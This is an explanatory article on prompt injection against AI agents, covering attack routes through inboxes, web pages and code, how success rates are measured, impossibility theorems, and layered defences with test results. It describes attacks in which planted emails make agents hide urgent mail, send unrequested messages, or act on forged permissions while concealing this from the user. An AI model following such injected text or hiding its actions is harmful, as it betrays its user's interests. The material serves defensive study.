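# Can prompt injection against AI agents be reduced to near zero, and how should agents be tested before release?

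## How injected instructions reach an agent, and how success is counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, so that the model does what the attacker wants. If the model is a chatbot that only answers questions, the harm is often limited to a bad answer. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, so a planted instruction can make it send a payment, delete a file or leak a document. Companies that build agents test them for this weakness before release and publish the results, mostly as percentages. To interpret those percentages, a reader needs to know how the attack works and what the testers counted.

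### An attack through the inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the morning's email and point out anything urgent. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the text of the new messages, including one from an attacker. That text goes into the model's context, the single stretch of text the model uses to work out its next step. The context now contains the attacker's words as well as the developer's standing instructions and the user's request.

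*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind, built for a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. In a spoofed marketing email, the attacker instructs the agent to mark a separate message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the agent makes the tool call and gives the user an ordinary summary of the remaining mail, so the user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect anything. The attack requires no stolen password or flaw in the mail server, because the user had already given the agent permission to change the mailbox, and the mail service receives the same call whether the instruction came from the user or the attacker.

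OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email that the company's own automated attacker wrote for a test inbox. The email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed the instructions, and sent the resignation letter instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar example in a post on browser agents, with the instructions in white text that a human reader cannot see. Real attackers have also begun targeting inboxes. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

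### Where the idea came from, and what it is not

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated told it to do something else. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this prompt injection. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, took the name from SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs any commands the input contains. Databases have a good remedy, the parameterised query, which passes the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar remedy for language models, but in an April 2023 update he called this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

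Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the person using the application supplies the hostile text. The attacks on a recruitment company's Twitter bot that same month were also direct, with members of the public getting the bot to post threats. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect injection, in which a third party plants the text and an innocent user's application picks it up. They demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion tools. They argued that having a model process material retrieved from outside is like running a stranger's program. They also noticed that an attacker may not need to script the attack in detail, because a model given only a goal can work out some of the steps.

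People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreaker as a user who works against the model's designer, typically to extract harmful content, and an injector as an outsider who works against the user. A model that refuses every request for dangerous information may therefore still forward its user's tax documents to a stranger, because forwarding documents is a normal task for an agent.

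### Surfaces and goals

A surface is a setting in which an agent works and can be attacked. Developers usually test four: coding, browsing, computer use (the agent operates a screen through mouse and keyboard) and connected accounts or other tools, such as an inbox. Attackers can hide instructions in different places on each surface. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers put them in code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed code changes; in sidebars and advertisements on web pages; and in the message and review fields that online services return. Anthropic points out that browsers are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document may carry instructions, and because a misled browser agent can take so many different actions.

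Some injected instructions take effect long after they reach the agent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during one task and changes its behaviour in an unrelated task weeks later. Instructions can also arrive in the description of a third-party tool or from another, compromised agent. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, and the attack success rates that developers publish mostly cover attacks within a single task.

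Attackers usually want to steal private data, destroy data, make unauthorised payments, or compromise the system on which the agent runs, for instance by having a coding agent insert a backdoor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, which reports the developer's pre-release tests, singles out agents that can both read private data and take actions, since that combination lets an attacker get the data out. It also notes that the attack scales easily, because one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, and the attacker need not know who the victims are.

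### Three rates from one set of results

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a specified test that make the agent carry out the attacker's goal. The invented results below show how widely the rate can vary under this definition. Testers set up ten scenarios, each with an ordinary task and a planted instruction, and give the attacker twenty attempts at each.

| Scenario | Successes in 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 5 attempts |
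|---|---|---|
| Sort an inbox | 2 | 44.7% |
| Draft meeting replies | 0 | 0% |
| Fix a bug in a program | 1 | 25% |
| Review a code change | 0 | 0% |
| Compare prices online | 0 | 0% |
| Book a hotel room | 1 | 25% |
| Fill in a web form | 0 | 0% |
| Tidy a shared folder | 0 | 0% |
| Pay an invoice | 0 | 0% |
| Update a calendar | 0 | 0% |

The attempt-level rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, here 4 out of 200, or 2%. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. The k-attempt rate is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts, here about 9.5% for k = 5.

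That last figure is the average, over all ten scenarios, of the chance that five attempts drawn at random from the twenty recorded include at least one success. The bug-fixing scenario had one success. The chance of missing it is 15/20, which leaves a 25% chance of including it. The inbox scenario had two successes, and the chance of missing both is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55.3%, which leaves 44.7%. The average over all ten scenarios is 9.5%. As the attacker gets more tries, the k-attempt rate rises from 2% at k = 1, which is the attempt-level rate, to 30% at k = 20, which is the scenario-level rate.

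All three figures are correct. A developer who wants the product to look safe could quote 2%, and a critic could quote 30%. The relevant figure depends on the attacker. An attacker who sends a single email to a stranger has a chance of success close to the attempt-level rate. The scenario-level rate is a better estimate for one who can keep writing to the same agent until something works.

Published results show similar gaps. In coding tests of Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on and no additional safeguards, Anthropic found that 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. In computer use, the attempt-level rate was almost identical at 0.54%, but attacks succeeded in only 1 of 14 scenarios. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in both tests, so there were about 45 successes in coding, spread over 13 scenarios, and about 15 in computer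 use, all in one scenario. Engineers can study and perhaps fix a single weak spot, but successes in 13 scenarios suggest a more general problem.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes, detectors that inspect incoming tool results for injected instructions, to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the attempt-level rate in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41% while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Differences this small may well be chance, but a reader who saw only one of these measures would conclude that the probes had helped or hurt, depending on which one it was.

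The success rate over k attempts can't be reliably calculated from the attempt-level rate alone. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, but real results rise more slowly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a Gray Swan benchmark put the success rate against that older model at 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would predict 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. One likely reason is that successes cluster, as in the invented table, so more tries at scenarios the agent resists well add little. The measured rate still rises substantially with more attempts, so users need to know how many attempts a quoted rate covers.

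An attack's chance of success depends on the surface the agent works on as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding setting. On a graphical interface, with the reasoning mode on and no safeguards, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

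Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Participants in the Gray Swan competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives a rate of about 3.2%; dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%. They also define success more strictly than many tests do. In most scenarios, the agent had to perform the harmful action and give the user a final answer that hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those also passed the concealment check, so its published rate was 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant for some purposes, because an agent may have already sent the money by the time the user notices the hijacking.

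### Static tests, adaptive attackers and threat models

A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks, run unchanged against every model. It takes little effort to run and allows fair comparison, but it only shows how a model handles attacks that somebody has already written. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, repeatedly revises the attack based on how the target responds. Nasr and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on two defences that rely on wording. One marks off trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Success rates were as low as 1% for a standard set of static attacks, but exceeded 95% against both defences when an automated search kept rewriting its attacks.

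The kind of attempt counted in a k-attempt rate therefore differs between tests. On the benchmark that Anthropic uses to compare its models with competitors, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attempts come from a library of 1,130 attacks that red-teamers (people who deliberately attack a system to find its failures) had found against other models. Fifteen attempts from a library are weaker than fifteen by someone who learns from each failure. Attackers described as "adaptive" also differ. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker had trained on earlier models and reused its attacks on the new one, while in the computer-use test it trained directly on the test cases.

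A threat model states what the attacker knows, controls and wants, and how many tries the rules allow. In the Gray Swan competition, the attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, saw the whole conversation so far, and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. The attacker did not see the full definitions of the agent's tools and could not continue the attack over several turns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full knowledge of the model's internals, access to the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and access to the final output alone. They also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, however much computation that takes.

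Most of these assumptions favour the attacker. Few criminals can read a victim's conversation with an agent before writing to them, and Anthropic adds that repeated attempts in the real world raise the chance of detection. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. But the bound holds only for the competition's scenarios and its participants' skills, and a better attacker could exceed it.

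### Three meanings of "zero"

In its weakest sense, zero means that no attack succeeded in a given test. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts each, when a set of safeguards called auto mode was on. Auto mode combines probes that check incoming material with an action classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. Without those safeguards, and with the reasoning mode on, attacks on the same model succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The zero therefore applies only to one product configuration and one set of attacks, and even after 1,290 failed attempts, the true success rate could be above zero. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, went well beyond this result.

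Zero can also mean a rate too low to matter in use. Whether a rate is that low depends on how many attacks agents encounter and how much harm each success does. If agents encountered a million injected texts and one in a thousand worked, agents would be hijacked a thousand times. That might be tolerable if the agents could only mislabel email, but hard to defend if they could move money. In its post on browser agents, Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about the lowest rates in their competition, because one deployed agent may process thousands of outside texts a day.

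The strictest meaning of zero is a guarantee against every possible attack. Nasr and colleagues explain that security researchers define such guarantees over all attackers who meet a stated condition, such as a limit on computing power, and not just the attackers seen so far. OpenAI calls guarantees of this kind "challenging" for prompt injection and expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. Testing can refute a guarantee with a single successful attack but can't establish one, because the next attacker may write something that no tester tried. Anyone who claims zero in this sense therefore has to argue from how the system is built.

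## The case that the success rate cannot reach zero

Some of the people who build, secure and study AI agents doubt that anyone can guarantee an agent will resist every prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company kept its browser agent on the market anyway. It expects to find new attacks before outsiders do and train the agent against them, which should make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out.

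Two weeks earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, had published a similar judgement by David C, one of its technical directors. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate the problem. He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to distrust any product whose seller claims it can "stop" them. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

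Simon Willison (2025) draws the harshest conclusion in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*: he can hardly imagine a case for releasing browser agents without completely reliable protection. In August 2025, Anthropic had reported that attacks on a trial version of its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time across 123 test cases, or 11.2% with new safeguards. Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". In his newsletter post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he wrote that catching 95% of attacks, as some filter sellers claim to do, is a failing grade in web security.

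That standard makes sense because attackers choose what they send. If a spam filter misses 5% of ordinary junk mail, an attacker who finds one message it misses can send that message to everybody. But the objection is weaker if finding the message takes months and the developer can train against it within days. The problem would then remain unsolved, but losses would stay small, which is roughly what OpenAI hopes for. Measured rates have also fallen well below 11.2% since Willison wrote. His objection therefore can't settle by itself whether a very low rate is achievable or good enough. The case that the rate cannot reach zero rests on three further arguments, about how models read text, what users mean, and what mathematicians can prove.

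### One stream of tokens

David C wrote his post because security professionals kept treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The program sends the name only after that structure is fixed, so the database can compare the name with its records but can't execute it, whatever the visitor typed.

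A language model has no step that fixes which parts of its input are instructions. Software turns everything in the context, trusted or not, into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the model predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model processes that line in the same way as the recruiter's own instructions. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to disregard commands between them. These measures change what the model tends to do, but text in the CV can still work as an instruction.

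Developers can't stop untrusted text from affecting a model's output either. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a model whose output did not depend on that text would be useless, since it could not summarise an email or answer a question about a page. People give an agent a web page because they want it to affect what the agent does next, whereas a database can store a name without the name changing how the database behaves.

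For this reason David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and would limit what they can do.

Developers build today's models to read instructions and data as a single stream, but they could build them differently. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, a design that represents data tokens differently from instruction tokens from the first layer onwards, so that an attacker can't forge the distinction by typing a marker. They also note that ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. That arrangement led to buffer overflows, in which a computer executes an attacker's data as code, and engineers needed about three decades of layered defences to contain them. This history supports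 both sides, since computers remained usable but no single repair was enough.

### What the user meant

Even a model that could tell perfectly which words came from outside would still need to work out which of them to act on. When a programmer tells a coding agent to do what a bug ticket says, the agent should follow the instructions in the ticket, even though a stranger wrote them. If the programmer asks only for a summary, the agent should follow none of them. The text and its origin are the same in both cases, so no mark on the text can determine whether the agent should follow it.

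*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defence that marks data for the model. Attacks still succeeded only when the model had been explicitly told to use the data as instructions. When told to follow the steps in a document, for example, the model carried out the marked steps with the developer's authority.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how well agents handle this distinction. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that company policy already authorised the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, while in the other the sender merely said that an automated reply would be fine. The agent received the emails under two requests from the user. One was to summarise pending mail, in which case it should send nothing, and the other was to reply and confirm receipt.

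Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied in over 97% of cases when the user had asked for replies, but also in about half of the cases when the user had asked only for a summary. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, sending unrequested replies in 85% to 88% of cases. Two detectors did little better than guessing at telling the two kinds of request apart. They could hardly have done well, because they were given only the email and not the user's request, but developers commonly run detectors on the untrusted text alone.

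Newer models also failed once the attacker adapted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an automated attacker write emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker had three separate runs per scenario, with up to 15 rounds of revision in each. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with under 1% for unoptimised emails. Most often, it forged an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission, which shows that an agent can easily mistake a stranger's claim about what the user wants for what the user actually wants. The best emails also worked on other companies' models, with success rates between 63.3% and 92.6%. These rates don't predict how often criminals would steal data, because the attacker could read the developer's instructions to the agent and any unauthorised email counted as a success.

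Clearer instructions from the user help a great deal. In another of their tests, a colleague's email made one request that the user had authorised, such as opening a ticket, and one that the user had not, such as confirming a deal to an outside company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outside company in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. OpenAI similarly warns users against telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

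Some defenders already judge text against the user's request. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a detector for web agents that checks whether acting on a piece of text would pull the agent away from its task, so it doesn't treat "Add to cart" as an attack in itself. The argument from intent therefore works against defences that examine only the text, but it doesn't rule out checks that compare an action with the request. Such checks work best when the request is precise, but people often use agents so that they don't have to spell out the work.

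### What the theorems prove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out a bad behaviour however rare it normally is. They score every sentence on a chosen behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and describe the model's output as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

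Here P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone prompts the model. The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero and that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the components differ enough: each further sentence drawn from P₋ must provide, on average, more than a fixed amount β of statistical evidence that it came from P₋ and not P₊. Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

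(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The prompt consists of sentences that the bad component is likely to produce. Each sentence multiplies that component's weight relative to the good one by roughly e^β, so a component with a tiny initial weight can dominate within a few sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with the Llama models that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log 1/α = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer and changed nothing else, the formula would give 3.8, so four sentences would be enough.

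Under these assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it offers little protection. But the assumptions are strong, especially the one that part of the model stays bad under every prompt. Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2, a 2023 model. Because nobody can extract the bad component, they used a copy of the model trained to misbehave in its place. The theorem also fits jailbreaking better than prompt injection, because it scores sentences as good or bad in themselves, while a hijacked agent usually does something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, for the wrong person.

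Two results from 2026 address prompt injection specifically. In one, Pant and colleagues argue that no model of the usual design can guarantee that its decisions about tools, refusals and memory depend only on what untrusted text means, and not on how the attacker encodes it. They give three reasons. Trusted and untrusted text share the same words, so the model can't always recover the source from its internal representations. Untrusted text also enters the calculation that produces the decision. Finally, training covers only finitely many of the endless phrasings available to an attacker.

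The last step of Pant and colleagues' argument shows that training cannot certify perfect prevention. This is weaker than their conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible, which would require every such model to have a working attack against it. A model may respond correctly to a phrasing that training has not checked, even though nobody can certify that it will. In the paper's small experiment, both models refused all five attacks.

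In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can be continuous (give similar prompts similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every result safe, all at once. If prompts change gradually from safe to unsafe, a continuous wrapper that leaves the safe ones unchanged must also leave the prompt at the boundary unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly safe. A computer has checked the proof. However, a prompt at the boundary may do no real harm, and the theorem doesn't cover safety training, filters on the model's output, human review, or classifiers that reject prompts outright, all of which developers rely on.

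Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own theorem uses the fewest assumptions about the model. It applies when two situations look identical to the agent even after it has checked everything it can. For example, a department head may really have approved a refund, or an attacker may have invented the approval. Because the agent has the same information in both cases, it must pay the refund with the same probability p. It will therefore pay the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuse the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. Better training can't reduce both errors, because the agent lacks the information to tell the two cases apart.

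An agent can still bring the attack success rate to zero here by always refusing, but it then turns away every honest claimant whose approval it can't verify. The developer can also supply the missing information, for example through signed messages, a lookup in company records, or a question to the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show such indistinguishable pairs always exist, since that depends on what the agent can check. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

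In practice, detectors face a related trade-off between catching injections and avoiding false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes a detector that blocked a harmless confirmation message. With its threshold set to keep false alarms rare, the same detector let through almost every injected text. The trade-off is not always this severe, since the detector PIGuard caught nearly every injection in another test set at a similarly low false-alarm rate.

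### The comparison with fraud

People, like agents, have to act on claims they can't check, and employers still hire them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) builds on this comparison. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or secrets. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that posed as a routine follow-up about a restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee data. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. OpenAI argues that spotting such an email is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

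OpenAI compares a safe agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee, and some of the lies will work, so the employer's software caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison with fraud. It argues that fraudsters exploit human inattention, trust and haste, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has a duty to fix, and that the analogy makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The criticism is fair for crude attacks that no attentive person would obey, such as a command hidden in white text, but less convincing for a forged approval, which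 could also fool a careful employee.

The comparison has a different weakness. A fraudster usually has to persuade people one at a time, and people believe different things. Every user of the same agent has the same model, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails often worked even on models from other companies. A failure rate that an employer would accept in one employee could therefore do far more damage in an agent with millions of users. The comparison is a good reason for developers to limit what an agent can do, but they can't use it to decide what failure rate to accept.

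### Existence and cost

A successful attack may exist without anyone being able to find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible messages of 50 tokens, and an attacker could know from a proof that one of them works without knowing which. Wolf and colleagues give a method for constructing their prompts, but it requires a good imitation of the model's bad component, and the theorem doesn't show how much effort that would take against a closed commercial model.

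Practical evidence is mixed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* reports that nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker, by contrast, often succeeded with its first email against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two tests differed in their models, the attackers' goals and the rules the assistants followed. Irarrázaval told his assistant never to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. The other assistant could send email whenever the user or a verifiable company policy allowed it, so the attacker only had to fake the permission. A flat ban gives an attacker much less room to persuade the assistant, but it also prevents useful work.

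These arguments are therefore strong evidence against any promise that training and filters will make an agent immune while it remains free to act on any outside claim that might be true. They don't set a minimum for the success rate that attackers achieve in practice, and a rate of one in a billion would be consistent with all of them. Whether they apply also depends on how the agent works. Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which separate software authorises the tool calls, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers machine-checked proofs for some agents that commit to a plan before they read anything untrusted. Those proofs don't extend to agents that choose each step as they go, which is how browser and coding agents usually work.

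## The case that training and layered safeguards can bring it close to zero

Even if a successful attack provably exists, an attacker has to find it before using it. Developers who are optimistic about current methods therefore plan to combine several imperfect defences to make the success rate so low that attacks are hardly worth attempting. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote that a well-trained model, probes and auto mode together bring the success rate down to "~0", according to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*.

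Anthropic had been more cautious in its earlier post on browser agents. It called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", particularly as models take more actions in the real world, and wrote that no browser agent is immune. It still hopes to build agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk from injection, so it trains the model to be harder to deceive and adds detectors to catch attacks that still deceive it.

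### Teaching a model whose instructions count

An agent's context contains text from several sources, and the software that assembles it labels each part. Developers train models to give these sources different levels of authority. The developer's standing instructions usually come first and the user's requests second, while a web page or email returned by a tool has no authority of its own. If a shop's assistant reads a product review that contains an instruction to issue a refund, the assistant should treat that instruction as part of the review.

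Developers can teach this ranking by training the model on example conversations in which a low-ranking source conflicts with a higher one, each paired with the response they want. For instance, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to email a file to someone. The desired response would summarize the page without sending the email, and training makes that response more likely. Developers also have to include examples of instructions the model should follow, such as a user's request for an answer in French, or the model will learn to ignore legitimate instructions too.

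The ranking is only a learned tendency, and it depends on correct labels. If a user pastes a stranger's email into a chat, the software labels the email as the user's own message. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says they may notice the model following instructions inside pasted text. Anthropic recommends marking the pasted text so that the model has the information it needs to rank it.

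### Practising on simulated attacks

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require them to write out the desired response. They let the model attempt a task and score the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they sound urgent or official. The score should also depend on whether the agent finished the user's task, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore every web page.

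This kind of training needs a steady supply of new attacks, or the model will learn to resist only the old ones. At OpenAI, some of the new attacks come from the automated attacker that wrote the resignation-letter email.

Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small and inexpensive model, shows how much a model's own resistance can improve. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against previous Claude models. The attacker succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and 19% on computer-use tasks. It succeeded against Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts on either kind of task. These tests measured the models alone, so added safeguards can't explain the difference.

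Haiku 5.5 did much worse in another test, Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks collected from red-teamers. In computer-use tasks, an attacker had a 24.4% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 0.2% in coding. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* also identifies graphical computer use as the model's main remaining weakness. The automated attacker may have learned tricks that worked on older models but no longer work on this one. Its low success rate is good evidence that training removed those weaknesses, but weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

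### Checking what comes in and what goes out

In Anthropic's browser product, the probes scan for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page, such as a fake button. When they find something suspicious, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour. Anthropic says it has improved both the detection and the adjustment. The defence can fail if the probes miss the attack or if the model obeys the injected text despite the adjustment.

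Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, the action classifier, to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The security blogger veganmosfet (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* that when Opus 5 is the agent, the classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same company. The classifier rates how severe an action is, and a firm rule blocks any attempt to send private data out.

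The classifier receives the tool calls but not the results that the tools return, which protects it from text that an attacker has placed in sources such as web pages. But without those results, it also lacks the evidence of an attack and has to judge the action by other signs. It can flag the deletion of a whole folder, which looks dangerous whatever the reason, but a bill payment looks normal even if an injected message has caused the agent to use the wrong account number.

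Auto mode therefore gives a defender two chances to stop an attack. If the probe misses an injection and the model follows it, the classifier may still stop the harmful action. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers independently to succeed.

### Results in the browser

Anthropic's published results are the most detailed available test of this approach. The table gives attempt-level rates for browser agents. The last four rows show results with reasoning mode on.

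| Product or model | Test | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 7.6% with old safeguards, 1.4% with new ones |
| Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% with auto mode |
| Mythos 5 | The same 129 environments | 29.7% | 0% with auto mode |
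| Opus 5 | The same 129 environments | 3.70% | 0% with auto mode |
| Sonnet 5 | The same 129 environments | 0.93% | 0% with auto mode |

The first two rows come from different tests, so their results aren't comparable with each other or with the last four. The Opus 4.5 test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques. The later test used attacks by professional red-teamers in environments the models had never seen in training, which Anthropic selected so that the agent always saw the attack. The rise from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 may therefore be due only to better attacks.

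Comparisons within a single test are more informative. In the Opus 4.5 test, Anthropic also ran three other models, each with the old safeguards and the new ones. The old safeguards stopped between 5% and 23% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the new ones stopped at least 80% for every model. Without any safeguards, Opus 4.5 was more resistant than the others. But attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Sonnet 4, an older model, with the new safeguards, and 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 with none. Much of the gain in that product came from the detectors.

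The later test supports the layered approach even more strongly. Anthropic made 9,030 attempts to hijack models without safeguards, testing Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with reasoning on and off, and Mythos 5 with it on. About 1,150 of these succeeded, based on the published percentages. With auto mode on, only 2 of another 9,030 attempts succeeded, both against Opus 4.8. The result hardly depended on how easily the model could be deceived, since Mythos 5 was hijacked in 71 of the 129 environments without safeguards and in none with them.

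These figures are for Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product whose agents can use a browser. They cover it with auto mode on and with every added safeguard removed, including auto mode. Anthropic always runs probes there, even for users who don't turn on auto mode. The browser results don't include a rate for probes alone, so those users can't tell from the test how well the product protects them.

### Results in coding and computer use

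The newest models have low published rates on the other two surfaces, but the added safeguards help less there. The table again gives attempt-level rates, with the number of broken scenarios in brackets, except for Opus 4.6.

| Surface | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0% over 200 attempts | – |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
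| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | 57.1% within 200 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
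| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% |

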